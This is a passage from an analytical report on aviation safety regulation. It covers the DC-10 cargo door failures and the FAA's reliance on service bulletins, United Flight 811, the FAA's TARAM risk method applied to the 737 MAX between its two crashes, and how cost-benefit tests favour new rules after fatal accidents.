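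All 67 people aboard survived, and 11 had minor injuries. The crew flew very well, but they were also lucky. No passengers were in the lounge, the part of the floor that gave way had no rows of seats on it, and some of the cables to the tail still worked.

The NTSB sent the FAA two safety recommendations on 6 July, less than four weeks after the accident. In A-72-97, the board asked the FAA to require a change that would make it physically impossible to stow the handle and close the vent door unless the lock pins were fully engaged. In A-72-98, it asked for vents between the cabin and the rear hold, so that a sudden loss of pressure in the hold would put less load on the floor. The board did not yet know why the latches had stopped short, but it was more concerned that the safeguards had not prevented the aircraft from leaving. It also wanted the aircraft to remain controllable if the hold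 lost pressure "for any reason", and vents would offer some protection even if the new lock failed.

### The agreement with McDonnell Douglas

John Shaffer, the head of the FAA, replied the next day. He wrote that every airline with DC-10s was checking the cargo doors every 100 flying hours and would carry out two of McDonnell Douglas's service bulletins within 300 flying hours. The FAA was considering further changes to the door. He added that complete venting might not be feasible, but that the agency would take the recommendations into account.

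FAA staff had drafted an emergency airworthiness directive after Windsor, but Shaffer's letter did not mention one. According to the FAA's online account of the Paris crash, McDonnell Douglas proposed to run its own campaign to modify the fleet instead, and the agency agreed. The manufacturer was to issue its bulletins as mandatory, but they had no legal force without an FAA order. *DC-10 Case* calls the arrangement a "gentleman's agreement" between Shaffer and the company.

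This defence had some merit. The aircraft in the Windsor accident had averaged nearly seven hours of flying a day since delivery, and at that rate an airline would use up the 300 hours in about six weeks. If every airline kept to the schedule, a directive might not have been much faster. FAA officials were still giving a version of this defence after the Paris crash. *Civair* (1974), a cable from the US Embassy in Ankara to Washington, describes a meeting that April between Turkish officials and two FAA officials, Oscar Bakke and Richard Sliff. The Turks asked repeatedly why the FAA had relied on bulletins. Bakke and Sliff conceded that in retrospect the agency should have issued directives, but said it had considered the bulletins adequate until the Paris crash.

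*DC-10 Case* attributes the agreement to commercial pressure. McDonnell Douglas was competing with Lockheed, which had a similar three-engined airliner, and the market had room for only one of the two because the Boeing 747 was already established. A directive is a public document, whereas the bulletins went only to DC-10 owners and attracted less attention. The FAA also still had a legal duty to promote aviation. Shaffer did not give this reason in his letter, so the motive is an inference. It is plausible because the FAA's own account describes the same sales contest and calls the manufacturer's proposal unprecedented for such an urgent safety problem.

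Whatever the motives behind it, the agreement was flawed, because the work Shaffer listed in reply to the NTSB did not include the new lock it had requested. Both bulletins he cited were older than the NTSB's recommendations. The board had written that it knew about the inspections already under way and the door's existing safety features, and that it wanted the changes "nevertheless".

The NTSB raised venting with the FAA again on 23 February 1973, saying that even partial venting could reduce the damage to the floor and the cables. Five days later it adopted its final report on Windsor, which called the lack of vents a significant hazard. The FAA still had not ordered any vents when the Turkish aircraft crashed a year later.

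### The Applegate memo

Dan Applegate also doubted that the modifications were good enough. He was head of project engineering at Convair, the subcontractor for the DC-10's cargo doors. About two weeks after Windsor, he wrote a memo to his superiors about what he considered "Band-Aid" fixes to the latches and locks. He wanted Convair to approach McDonnell Douglas and work out something more secure. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* (2026), an article on an aviation company's blog, dates the memo to 27 June 1972.

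Convair's managers did not pass the warning on. Their contract contained what *DC-10 Case* calls a "reliance clause", which required Convair to raise any disagreement with the design philosophy during design or pay for later changes. DC-10s were already leaving the production line, so if Convair argued that the door needed a new lock, it risked paying to modify all of them. According to MiGFlug, the memo became known only when lawyers searched the company's files after the Paris crash.

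The FAA and McDonnell Douglas knew about the hazard without Applegate's memo. They had already seen a door come off, and the NTSB had publicly told them that the lock needed to be different. But the memo could have shown them that an engineer at the firm responsible for the doors had no confidence in the proposed repairs, which might have made the informal agreement harder to defend. The clause was presumably meant to bring out objections early, but after Windsor it made it expensive for the subcontractor to tell its customer about new ones.

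### Paris

On 3 March 1974 Turkish Airlines Flight 981, a DC-10, left Orly airport for London. A strike at British Airways had filled it with extra passengers. About ten minutes after take-off, between 11,000 and 12,000 feet, the rear cargo door blew off and the floor above it collapsed. Six passengers fell out, still in their seats. The collapse cut all the cables to the elevators, and the nose dropped. The plane hit the forest of Ermenonville 77 seconds later at about 800 km/h, and all 346 people aboard died.

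The door had failed in almost the same way as at Windsor and at nearly the same height, but this floor was carrying far more weight. BEA considers the extra weight the reason this aircraft crashed while the one at Windsor landed. The FAA adds that the Turkish aircraft's modified seating layout made the damage worse.

When investigators recovered the door, they found that a support plate was missing. McDonnell Douglas had designed the plate after Windsor to stop anyone forcing the handle down, and had described it in Service Bulletin 52-37, dated 3 July 1972. According to the manufacturer's records, it had fitted the plate before delivering the aircraft. In fact someone had started the job by roughly cutting a bevel on the lock tube but had never finished, and nobody noticed at delivery.

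Other work had made the door more dangerous. The lock pins were out of adjustment and would have stopped 1.6 mm short even if the latches had closed properly. The warning switch was also badly adjusted, and somebody had added a shim, or thin spacer, that was not of aircraft quality to a related switch. Investigators tested a door set up the same way and could close the vent door without unusual force. The man who closed the vent door at Orly remembered no difficulty. The FAA suspects that he may have forced it, as at Windsor, but the tests support his account. If he was right, he did not feel the resistance that the Detroit ramp worker had to overcome with his knee, which could have warned him that something was wrong.

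A small window in the door let someone check the pins by eye, but nobody looked through it at Orly. The window was also so narrow that NTSB staff who inspected several DC-10s after the crash had trouble seeing the pins even with a flashlight.

The French commission of inquiry published its findings in February 1976 in *Rapport final sur l'accident survenu le 3 mars 1974, en forêt d'Ermenonville* (Secrétariat d'État aux Transports). The commission judged that all these risks had been evident "nineteen months earlier" at Windsor and that no effective correction had followed (*Conclusions TC-JAV*, a transcription from the British government's translation). The interval was in fact nearly 21 months, from 12 June 1972 to 3 March 1974.

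The commission also criticised the use of bulletins, which left the changes optional and did not properly alert the people concerned. It recommended that regulators issue a directive whenever safety could be at serious risk, "whatever the financial repercussions", a stricter standard than the cost-benefit tests new rules usually have to pass.

### Would a directive have prevented the crash?

The FAA is unsure that making the fix mandatory would have prevented the crash, because the aircraft's records already showed the work as done. The doubt is reasonable. If the agency had required the support plate in July 1972, someone at the factory might still have recorded the plate as installed when it wasn't, and Turkish Airlines would still have believed the records.

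A directive would have made it more likely that someone checked, though. When the FAA finally issued one in March 1974, it also sent inspectors round the DC-10 fleet to make sure airlines had fully complied. The checks that Shaffer described in 1972 were the airlines' own. An FAA inspector who opened up the door of the Turkish aircraft could have seen that the plate was missing.

The FAA's doubt also applies only to a directive based on the first bulletins, and the NTSB had asked for more than those. McDonnell Douglas eventually designed the kind of lock the board wanted, which it called a "closed loop". The vent door could not close unless the latches were engaged and locked. The company published the design as Service Bulletin 52-49 on 25 October 1973, and the NTSB later agreed that it would satisfy A-72-97. The remedy was available more than four months before the Paris crash, but no airline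 had to install it. Whether an order that autumn would have led to the Turkish aircraft being modified in time depends on how long the FAA would have given airlines to comply.

Vents in the floor would have helped regardless of what the door's records showed. It is less certain that they would have saved the aircraft, since the NTSB claimed only that partial venting could reduce the damage, and the floor of the Turkish Airlines plane was heavily loaded. Still, the FAA could have interrupted the sequence at either the lock or the floor, and it had ordered no changes to either. This is a more serious failure than choosing a bulletin over a directive, because a directive limited to the 1972 bulletins would have left both recommendations unmet.

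*DC-10 Case* reports that critics called the changes made after the DC-10's crashes "tombstone technology". In partial defence, it argues that regulators have to balance safety against cost, and that often only a severe accident reveals how much risk the public will accept. That may be true of some hazards, but not of this one. Nobody at the FAA or McDonnell Douglas argued that passengers should accept an occasional lost door. They thought they had dealt with the problem. The Windsor accident, which killed no one, had shown them the cause and the remedies, and the accident-learning loop failed between the NTSB's recommendation and the FAA's order.

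### The directives that followed

The FAA sent its first directive by telegram on 6 March 1974, according to the NTSB (the FAA's account gives 7 March). It required airlines to carry out the three bulletins of May, June and July 1972 immediately, unless they had already fitted the closed-loop lock. It also required a flight crew member to check every cargo door before each flight.

On 22 March, the NTSB (1974) wrote to Alexander Butterfield, now head of the FAA, that this was the FAA's first mandatory action on the door. The board expected it to reduce the risk substantially, but said it still fell short of recommendation A-72-97 because it did not make false locking physically impossible. The board asked the FAA to make the closed-loop lock compulsory at once, to order changes to the floor as soon as practicable and to require a better window for checking the pins. The FAA amended its directive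 the same day to require the closed-loop lock.

| Date | Change to the DC-10's door or floor | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 May 1972 | Bulletin 52-27: thicker wiring for the latch motors | No |
| 3 July 1972 | Bulletin 52-37: support plate to stop forced closing | No |
| 6 July 1972 | NTSB recommends a new lock and floor vents | No |
| 25 October 1973 | Bulletin 52-49: closed-loop lock | No |
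| 6 March 1974 | First directive, three days after Paris: the 1972 bulletins | Yes |
| 22 March 1974 | Directive amended: closed-loop lock | Yes |
| 6 July 1974 | Second directive: further door changes by 1 December | Yes |
| 1975 | Directive on the floors of all wide-bodied airliners | Yes |

The FAA's second airworthiness directive on the DC-10's doors (1974) took effect two years to the day after the NTSB made its original recommendations. Airlines had until 1 December 1974 to modify the vent doors, replace the viewing windows, revise the markings on the doors and rewire the latch motors. On some versions they also had to add a port for viewing the centre door's lock.

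Dealing with the floor took longer. At the April meeting in Ankara, Gündüz Güngen, Turkey's director general of air transport, said he was not convinced that the DC-10 would be fully airworthy without vents, a stronger floor and changes to the controls. Bakke and Sliff replied that no modern jet's floor could withstand the sudden loss of a cargo door at full pressure, and that venting was not practical, though the FAA was still studying it. They accepted that the pilot must be able to keep control even if the floor failed, and had told McDonnell Douglas to propose ways to protect the systems that ran through it. Güngen later told an American diplomat that the meeting had settled his doubts about safety but not the question of who would pay.

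By the following year the FAA had decided that floors could be made safe after all. Its 1975 directive required changes that would let the floor survive a sudden large hole in the fuselage, and it covered the Boeing 747, the Lockheed L-1011 and the Airbus A300 as well as the DC-10. The directive, issued after the fatal crash, went further than the NTSB's 1972 recommendation, which concerned one hold on one type of aircraft.

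In 1980 the FAA wrote these lessons into its standards for new designs. Manufacturers now had to allow for a hole of area *H* = *PA*, where *A* is the cross-sectional area of the fuselage and *P* is a factor set by the rule. The upper limit on *H* was 20 square feet, about the size of the DC-10's rear cargo door. Outward-opening doors had to have a way to check the lock directly by eye and a reliable warning in the cockpit, and an aircraft had to be unable to reach an unsafe pressure with a door unlocked.

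In 2003 the FAA found a similar risk to the floor on some Boeing 767s. If the rear hold lost pressure, insulation blankets could block the flow of air, which might damage the floor and the control cables, as had happened on the DC-10. On 16 June the FAA ordered airlines to fit new blankets, a change that affected about 739 aircraft worldwide. It does not link the order to any crash.

### United Airlines Flight 811

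The 747 also had a cargo door problem. On its forward door, eight steel latches turned around pins on the sill. When a worker closed the outside handle, metal plates called lock sectors slid across the open mouths of the latches. Boeing made the plates of aluminium because it intended them only to block the handle if a latch was out of place, which would alert the worker. It assumed that a switch would cut power to the latch motor once the handle was closed, so the plates would never have to hold the latches against the motor.

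On 10 March 1987 a Pan Am 747 climbing out of London could not hold cabin pressure, and the crew turned back. After landing, the forward cargo door was found open about an inch and a half along the bottom, although the handle was closed and the cockpit warning light was off. The latches had turned and bent the lock sectors out of the way. Investigators concluded that ground staff, who had closed the door by hand that day, had probably wound the latches backwards by mistake.

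This time the FAA issued a directive requiring airlines to reinforce the lock sectors with steel. It came on 1 July 1988, nearly 16 months after the incident. The FAA's *United Airlines 811, N4713U* notes that United had scheduled the work on one of its 747s for April 1989. On 24 February 1989, that aircraft was climbing through about 22,000 feet after leaving Honolulu when the forward cargo door opened and tore away part of the cabin wall. Nine passengers were swept out and lost at sea. The crew shut down two damaged engines and landed back at Honolulu.

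Unlike the DC-10's operators in 1972, United was legally required to make the repair, but it still had time left to comply. Five weeks after the accident, the FAA shortened the schedule and told airlines to resume checking the latches through the view ports in the door. The NTSB listed Boeing and the FAA's slow response to the Pan Am incident among the contributing factors.

The earlier accidents also misled the investigators. Because people had blamed ground staff for the DC-10 and Pan Am doors, they concentrated on how someone might have closed this one badly. The NTSB concluded in its first report, in April 1990, that earlier damage to the lock had let the door look secure when it was not fully latched. That autumn a deep-sea submersible recovered the door from the Pacific. The door showed that the latches had closed properly and then turned back towards open, bending the lock sectors.

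The NTSB decided that a faulty switch or wiring had most likely allowed the latch motor to run before take-off. In June 1991 a short circuit opened the cargo door of another United 747 on the ground in New York, which confirmed that this could happen and cast doubt on the explanation of the Pan Am incident. That mistaken explanation might not have mattered if United had already done the repair, because the steel was meant to hold the latches in place whether a person or a motor tried to turn them. But the NTSB was not sure the steel was strong enough, and asked for devices to limit the force that the motor or a hand tool could apply.

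Three weeks after the United accident, the main cargo door of an Evergreen DC-9 freighter opened as the aircraft took off from an air force base in Texas, and it crashed while trying to return. Doors had opened on DC-9s before, and the NTSB criticised the FAA for not having required a change to the door warning system. The FAA started to review the design of cargo doors on other airliner types only after these two accidents, 15 years after Paris. It compared the doors with the standard it had written because of the DC-10, and issued numerous directives for those that did not meet it.

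## Deciding whether to keep flying: the 737 MAX between its two crashes

The 747 that lost its door near Honolulu was flying legally, because the FAA had given United time to do the repair. Whenever a crash exposes a fault in an aircraft type and the permanent fix isn't ready, a regulator has to decide whether to ground the type or let it carry passengers under interim measures, such as extra inspections or new instructions for pilots. British officials let the Comet fly again in March 1954 without knowing what was wrong with it. When the FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying in November 2018, it knew roughly what the fault was and had a formula for estimating the risk of waiting, but a second MAX crashed four months later.

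### The FAA's formula

Until 2011, FAA engineers relied on experience to judge most risks to airliners in service. Since then they have used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. When they learn of a fault, they first assess it quickly without numbers. If the danger is urgent, the FAA issues an emergency airworthiness directive and calculates the risk later. Otherwise the engineers calculate the risk first, and a panel called the Corrective Action Review Board decides whether to order a fix and how soon.

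The method measures risk to the whole fleet and risk to one person on board. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, in a draft revision, gives the basic formula for fleet risk, which in slightly simplified notation is:

*Fleet risk* = *F* × *U* × *N* × *T* × *P* × *S*

*F* is how often the fault occurs per flight hour, *U* is the hours each aircraft flies per day, *N* is the number of aircraft and *T* is the number of days. Their product is the expected number of times the fault occurs. *P* is the probability that the fault, once it occurs, leads to an accident. *S* is the share of people on board that such an accident usually kills, which the FAA takes from past accidents. Multiplying all six gives the expected number of fatal accidents, with an accident that kills half the people on board counted as half. Multiplying that by the number of people on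 board gives the expected deaths.

*Individual risk* = *F* × *P* × *S*

This is the chance of being killed per hour of flight, so the size of the fleet doesn't matter.

Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million flight hours, and one in 100 occurrences causes a crash that kills everyone on board. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 20 years will fly 60 million hours, so the fault should occur six times and cause an expected 0.06 crashes. Each passenger's risk of dying is only one in a billion per flight hour. A fault can therefore pose very little danger to any one passenger and still be likely enough to kill somebody across the fleet that the FAA will want it fixed.

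Parts that wear out need a different calculation, because they fail more often as they age. Engineers use the age of each aircraft to estimate how many will develop the defect, then multiply by the chance that nobody finds it in time. A design error has no frequency of its own, because every aircraft has it from the start, so the handbook advises counting another event in the sequence leading to the accident. For the MAX, the obvious event to count was a false sensor reading.

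The FAA compares the results with a set of guidelines. The main ones from 2011, as reproduced in the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), are these:

| Risk | Guideline | If the risk is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet, over its remaining life, with no fix | 0.02 fatal accidents | A fix may be necessary |
| Individual, with no fix | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | A fix may be necessary |
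| Fleet, while the fix is under way | 3 deaths | The fix is taking too long |
| Individual, while the fix is under way | 1 in 1 million per flight hour | Consider urgent action and minimise passenger flights |
| Individual, while the fix is under way | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | Carry no passengers |

The third guideline governs most decisions about waiting. Engineers set the expected deaths at three and solve the fleet formula for *T*, the time the regulator, manufacturer and airlines have to complete the fix. Three expected deaths is equivalent to a 2 per cent chance of losing an aircraft with 150 people aboard.

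None of these figures triggers a grounding automatically. Only the FAA's Administrator can ground an aircraft type, and the National Academies thought it right that engineers had no set threshold for grounding. The last line of the table is the closest to such a threshold, but only an extremely dangerous aircraft would reach it. That level of risk is a thousand times the average risk of death on an American airliner, which is about one in 100 million per flight hour.

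### From Lion Air to Ethiopian Airlines

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a nearly new MAX, crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, which triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushes the nose down. The pilots could not regain control. Boeing had not told MAX pilots that MCAS existed, because it assumed they would recognise the symptoms and respond with a procedure they already knew.

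Boeing issued a bulletin to pilots on 6 November, and the FAA followed with an emergency airworthiness directive the next day. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, airlines had to revise the flight manual to explain what pilots should do if a bad sensor reading made the aircraft trim itself nose-down. The FAA said in the directive that the fault could end in a crash, but it did not name MCAS. Boeing was to change the software, but until then the fleet's safety depended mainly on pilots carrying out the procedure in time.

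The FAA completed its best-known analysis of the problem on 3 December, almost four weeks after the directive. According to The Columbian, the FAA projected that the MAX would have 15.4 fatal crashes, killing 2,921 people, if nobody fixed the software. The projection covered the life of a fleet that would grow to 4,800 aircraft. Published accounts of that lifetime range from 30 to 45 years. The FAA assumed that 99 of every 100 crews would follow the directive successfully within ten seconds, and that the fix would take about seven months.

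On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after MCAS again responded to a faulty sensor, killing all 157 people aboard. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China and the European Union had done so.

The public learned of the December analysis nine months later, when the House Transportation Committee released it at a hearing. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said the agency had "rolled the dice on the safety of the traveling public", according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019).

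### Why waiting looked tolerable

The projection of fifteen crashes was 750 times the FAA's guideline of 0.02 and left no doubt that the software needed fixing. But it assumed that the fleet would fly for decades with the fault uncorrected, which nobody was proposing. The FAA had to decide whether to ground about 400 aircraft or let them fly for seven months.

This report estimates the risk over those months from the published totals; the arithmetic is not the FAA's. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 45 years accumulates 216,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes is one per 14,400 aircraft-years. Four hundred aircraft flying for seven months accumulate about 233 aircraft-years. At the same rate, the expected number of crashes is 233 divided by 14,400, or 0.016, which is about one chance in 60.

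This estimate is probably too low, because Boeing would have taken many years to build 4,800 aircraft. If the average fleet over the period were half that size, the same 15 crashes would occur over half as much flying, and the interim risk would double to about 0.03. A shorter fleet life would raise it further.

The FAA's totals imply about 190 deaths in each crash, so the interim risk comes to roughly three to six expected deaths. The guideline limit was three, so the estimates didn't clearly support either grounding the aircraft or letting it keep flying.

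The risk to an individual passenger looked better. If each aircraft flew about 3,000 hours a year, a passenger's chance of being killed by the fault was between two and five in 100 million per hour of flight. That is several times the average risk of flying in the United States, but below the guideline for making any fix on the basis of individual risk. An official who trusted the inputs could reasonably have thought the MAX was safe enough to fly for another seven months.

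### The figure for pilots

The weakest input was the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail. The formula multiplies this failure rate by all the other inputs, as part of *P*, the probability that the fault leads to an accident. If ten crews in 100 would fail, the expected number of crashes is ten times higher.

| Crews who fail | Expected crashes in seven months | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
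| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 0.016 to 0.03 | 3 to 6 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.16 to 0.3 | 30 to 60 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.8 to 1.6 | 150 to 310 |

These figures are also the author's calculations. The bottom row is not a realistic death toll, because a second crash would have grounded the aircraft, as it did. But the table shows that the decision depended almost entirely on a number nobody had measured.

The limited evidence available suggested a worse figure. The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew had landed safely. So two crews were known to have faced the problem on passenger flights, and one had lost the aircraft. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and neither crew had seen the directive. But unless the directive made an enormous difference, these cases gave no support to the belief that 99 crews in 100 would cope.

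Boeing had better evidence from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test. If a professional test pilot could miss the ten-second limit, probably more than one airline crew in 100 would miss it too, especially with several other alarms going off.

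The FAA's figure may have been little more than a guess. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he once estimated the chance of pilots mishandling a different failure by asking several FAA pilots. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on one in 100 as a reasonable average. He said TARAM "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". Jones did not work on the MAX analysis, so his account is only indirect evidence of how the FAA chose the same number for the MAX.

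DeFazio called the assumption about crews "tragically wrong", but also said that the FAA's analysis had turned out to be correct. These claims are hard to reconcile. The chance of another crash between 3 December and 10 March was about 1 per cent on the FAA's numbers, but between 30 and 50 per cent if half of all crews would fail. It is much more likely that the FAA had underestimated the danger than that the Ethiopian crash was very bad luck.

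### The FAA's defence

Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, defended the agency's earlier decision. The FAA had issued the emergency directive within days of the first crash, and Aerospace America (2019) quoted him as saying that "immediate aggressive action was being taken". He said the December analysis was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing should have to fix the software. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA had used other TARAM results to support the November directive, and another, finished on 12 March, to support the grounding. Boeing said that its own analysis was consistent with the FAA's and that the review board had considered the directive and the bulletin sufficient until the new software was ready.

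The FAA had issued an order, and it wanted the software changed long before the fleet could fly the hours in which it expected 15 crashes, so it is wrong to say that it foresaw those crashes and did nothing. But this doesn't address the objection that the order relied on pilots whose performance nobody had tested.

An FAA spokesman also said that such analyses tend to overstate risk, partly because they take the most conservative approach. The Wall Street Journal reported this in an article that the insurance news site ProgramBusiness reposted as *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. The spokesman's claim may be true of some inputs, but assuming that 99 per cent of crews will succeed is not conservative. In its draft handbook, the FAA also tells engineers not to use deliberately conservative estimates, because exaggerated risks can draw staff and money away from real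 ones.

The agency's view of the Lion Air crew may have made the assumption easier to accept. The House Transportation Committee reported that on 14 February 2019, less than four weeks before a second crew failed as well, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told DeFazio and a colleague that the crash was a "one off" and blamed poor pilot performance. If the Lion Air pilots had been unusually weak, their failure would be little evidence of how other crews would do.

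### The case for grounding early

Michael Stumo's daughter Samya died on the Ethiopian flight. In *Statement of Michael Stumo*, written for a Senate hearing, Stumo (2020) accepted that people could argue about what Boeing and the FAA should have known before the Lion Air crash, but wrote that after it "there is no excuse."

His argument is stronger than a general demand to ground any aircraft type that crashes. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew that one bad sensor could set off repeated nose-down commands, and had said in writing that they could cause a crash. It therefore had good evidence that the fault was dangerous but weak evidence on whether pilots could deal with it, and it treated that uncertainty as a reason to keep flying.

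Another advantage of grounding is that officials can reverse it. If the FAA had grounded the MAX in November and then found that nearly all crews could cope, it could have let the fleet fly again within weeks. It could have tested this by putting ordinary airline pilots in simulators without warning them what was coming. It could even have run these tests first, at very little cost, and grounded the fleet only if the results were bad.

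The case against grounding an aircraft type after a first crash is that regulators rarely know so soon whether the design is at fault. If they grounded every type until they were sure, they would often ground safe aircraft. Airlines would cancel flights, and some passengers would drive instead, which is more dangerous per mile than flying. Grounding 400 737 MAX aircraft for seven months would have removed about 700,000 hours of flying, if each flew 3,000 hours a year. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of a crash during those hours was only about 2 or 3 per cent.

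A grounding can also last much longer than expected, because the regulator has to be satisfied that the aircraft is safe before it can fly again. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. A regulator that had grounded several aircraft types needlessly might have more trouble getting airlines and other governments to support the next grounding.

TARAM doesn't quantify any of these costs. According to an FAA office manual quoted by the National Academies, the agency does not generally assess economic losses directly, though it sometimes considers a loss of public confidence in the industry or the FAA. The costs of a needless grounding are also hard to measure afterwards, because if no crash follows, no one can tell whether the grounding prevented one. For example, no one can know whether a Boeing 787 would have crashed if the FAA had not grounded the fleet of about 50 aircraft in January 2013,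 after two battery failures that killed nobody. The FAA lifted the order about three months later, once Boeing had redesigned the battery installation.

The 787 grounding showed that the FAA could ground an aircraft without waiting for deaths. It had a stronger reason to ground the MAX, since 189 people had already died. The 787 fleet was smaller and cheaper to stop, but the MAX fleet was also small compared with what it would become. On balance, a short grounding in November 2018, lasting at least until somebody had tested how ordinary crews responded, seems better than waiting.

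### The 2022 review

Congress ordered an independent review of TARAM in 2020, after a campaign by Tarek Milleron, Samya Stumo's uncle. The National Academies appointed a committee, but the FAA declined to discuss the MAX analysis with it. The review therefore covers the method in general and couldn't determine how the agency arrived at its figure for crews. Milleron told The Columbian that he was astonished at how the FAA "continues to stonewall".

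The committee accepted TARAM's basic structure, including multiplying the likelihoods of the steps that lead to an accident. Most of its 13 recommendations concerned the quality of the inputs and what officials do with the results. It found that TARAM had no proper way to assess how reliably crews perform, and asked the FAA to collect data on pilots, cabin crew and mechanics in a wide range of situations. Such data would have been directly relevant to the MAX.

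The National Academies also criticised the use of single best estimates. Engineers sometimes varied one input to see how the result changed, but they did so at their own discretion and had no rules for choosing the range. The committee wanted the FAA to calculate the uncertainty in each result and decide in advance how to act on it. It argued that an analysis cannot settle a decision with enough confidence if the plausible results fall on both sides of a guideline. The MAX would have been such a case, because modest changes to the crew figure moved the interim risk from near the limit to far above it.

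Other findings suggest that the FAA had neglected the method. It had not updated the handbook since 2011, and the accident rates behind the guidelines dated from 2002 to 2006. The agency had only one recognised expert in TARAM and no formal training programme. Its main safety database lacked worldwide operational data, a serious gap given that the aircraft it oversees fly all over the world. Requests for data could take months. The committee asked the FAA to train more specialists and to study whether outsiders could review its most important analyses.

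The FAA said publicly that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was carefully reviewing the report. Jones had heard from former colleagues that the agency had already begun setting up a group to improve its analyses.

### The draft handbook

In March 2025 the FAA published drafts of a revised handbook and policy statement for public comment, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025) by MARPA, a trade association for makers of aircraft parts. The revision addresses some of the committee's criticisms. The FAA recommends but does not require that engineers recalculate the risk with high and low values when an important input rests on judgement, and it gives human reliability as a typical example. This falls short of the full uncertainty analysis the committee wanted.

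Engineers should also check their inputs against what has already happened. Even if 400 MAXs had been flying since the type entered service in May 2017, the crash rate in the December analysis would have predicted fewer than 0.1 crashes by the end of October 2018, but there had been one. The FAA could have replied that pilots now had the directive, but it would then have had to justify its estimate of how much the directive reduced the risk.

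The draft also has a stricter guideline for cases like the MAX. When the interim programme is meant to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident, the limit on expected deaths while the fix is under way is one instead of three. The part of the 2011 table that the National Academies reproduced does not include this guideline.

By the same arithmetic, and still assuming that 99 per cent of crews would cope, the MAX would have reached one expected death between five and ten weeks after 3 December. The time allowed for the fix would have run out by about mid-February 2019, several weeks before the Ethiopian crash. The FAA would not have had to ground the fleet then, because the guidelines don't require any action. But its review board would have had to agree to exceed the limit while the software still wasn't ready.

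## Justifying a new rule: how cost-benefit tests favour action after deaths

FAA engineers worked out how long the 737 MAX could wait for its new software using guidelines that limit the risk to passengers and include little about repair costs. A new rule for the whole industry has to pass a cost-benefit test instead. Under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, a federal agency can adopt a regulation only after "a reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs. For an expensive rule, the FAA has to estimate both in dollars. Much of the benefit usually consists of deaths avoided, and the easiest way to estimate future deaths is to count past ones. A rule is therefore easier to justify when the hazard it addresses has already killed people than when an equally dangerous hazard hasn't.

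Presidents have issued orders of this kind since 1978, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. The National Academies' *Barriers*, from the same late-1990s review of the FAA's certification work, reported that until shortly before then the agency could not adopt an NTSB recommendation as a rule unless it could document that the benefits exceeded the costs. Even after that changed, the FAA rarely adopted one without such documentation. The NTSB has no duty to weigh costs, so it can recommend changes that the FAA cannot easily justify.

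### The formula

In its simplest form, the calculation is:

*Benefit* = *A* × *D* × *e* × *V*

*A* is the number of accidents the FAA expects without the rule, *D* is the number of deaths in each, *e* is the share of those accidents the rule would prevent, and *V* is the official value of a statistical life. The FAA adds other losses, such as the destroyed aircraft, and compares the total with what airlines and manufacturers would have to spend. It also discounts future amounts, so at 7 per cent a year, a life saved ten years from now counts for about half as much as one saved today.

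The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in March 2026, puts the value of a statistical life (*V*) at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure comes from estimates of what people will pay for small reductions in risk, and is not a price for any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to avoid one expected death.

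### The same hazard, calculated twice

Suppose a fault in airliners will cause one crash every 20 years on average, and each crash will kill 100 people. New equipment would prevent 80 per cent of these crashes and cost $500 million over the next 20 years. If one such crash happened in the past 20 years, an analyst who projects the record forward will expect one more. Leaving out discounting, the benefit is:

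1 × 100 × 0.8 × $14.2 million = $1,136 million

The rule passes easily. Now suppose the aircraft and the fault are the same, but by luck the first crash hasn't happened yet. The record contains no accidents, so the same method gives:

0 × 100 × 0.8 × $14.2 million = $0

Such luck would not be unusual. If crashes happen independently at an average of one every 20 years, there is a 37 per cent chance that any given 20 years will pass without one. There is also a 26 per cent chance of two or more, which would make the equipment look at least twice as valuable as it is. The equipment would save the same expected number of lives in each case.

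An analyst doesn't have to enter zero for *A*, because engineers can estimate it from the way the fault works, much as they do when assessing the risk of an aircraft already in service. But airlines can dispute an estimated crash more easily than a real one. If officials think there is a one-in-ten chance that the engineers are right about the fault, the expected benefit falls to $114 million and the rule fails the test.

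Sometimes the FAA doesn't quantify the benefit of a proposed rule. In 2013 the NTSB recommended that all turbine-powered aircraft carry flight recorders, which the United States requires on airliners but not on most smaller aircraft. The FAA estimated the cost at about $20,000 per aircraft and $180 million in total, but said it had "no way of estimating the number of lives that could be saved".

The NTSB did have evidence that recorders save lives. In November 2005 a Cessna Caravan crashed near Moscow after ice built up on its wing. Caravans had crashed this way before, but this was one of the first with recorders, because Russia required them. The data showed that the published minimum speeds for flying in ice were too low, and The Air Current reports that investigators then realised their conclusions about several earlier crashes had been incomplete. Cessna and the regulators acted promptly.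 But a recorder saves lives only through what investigators learn from it, and nobody can say beforehand what that will be. The formula therefore assigns little or no value to equipment meant to help investigators learn from accidents.

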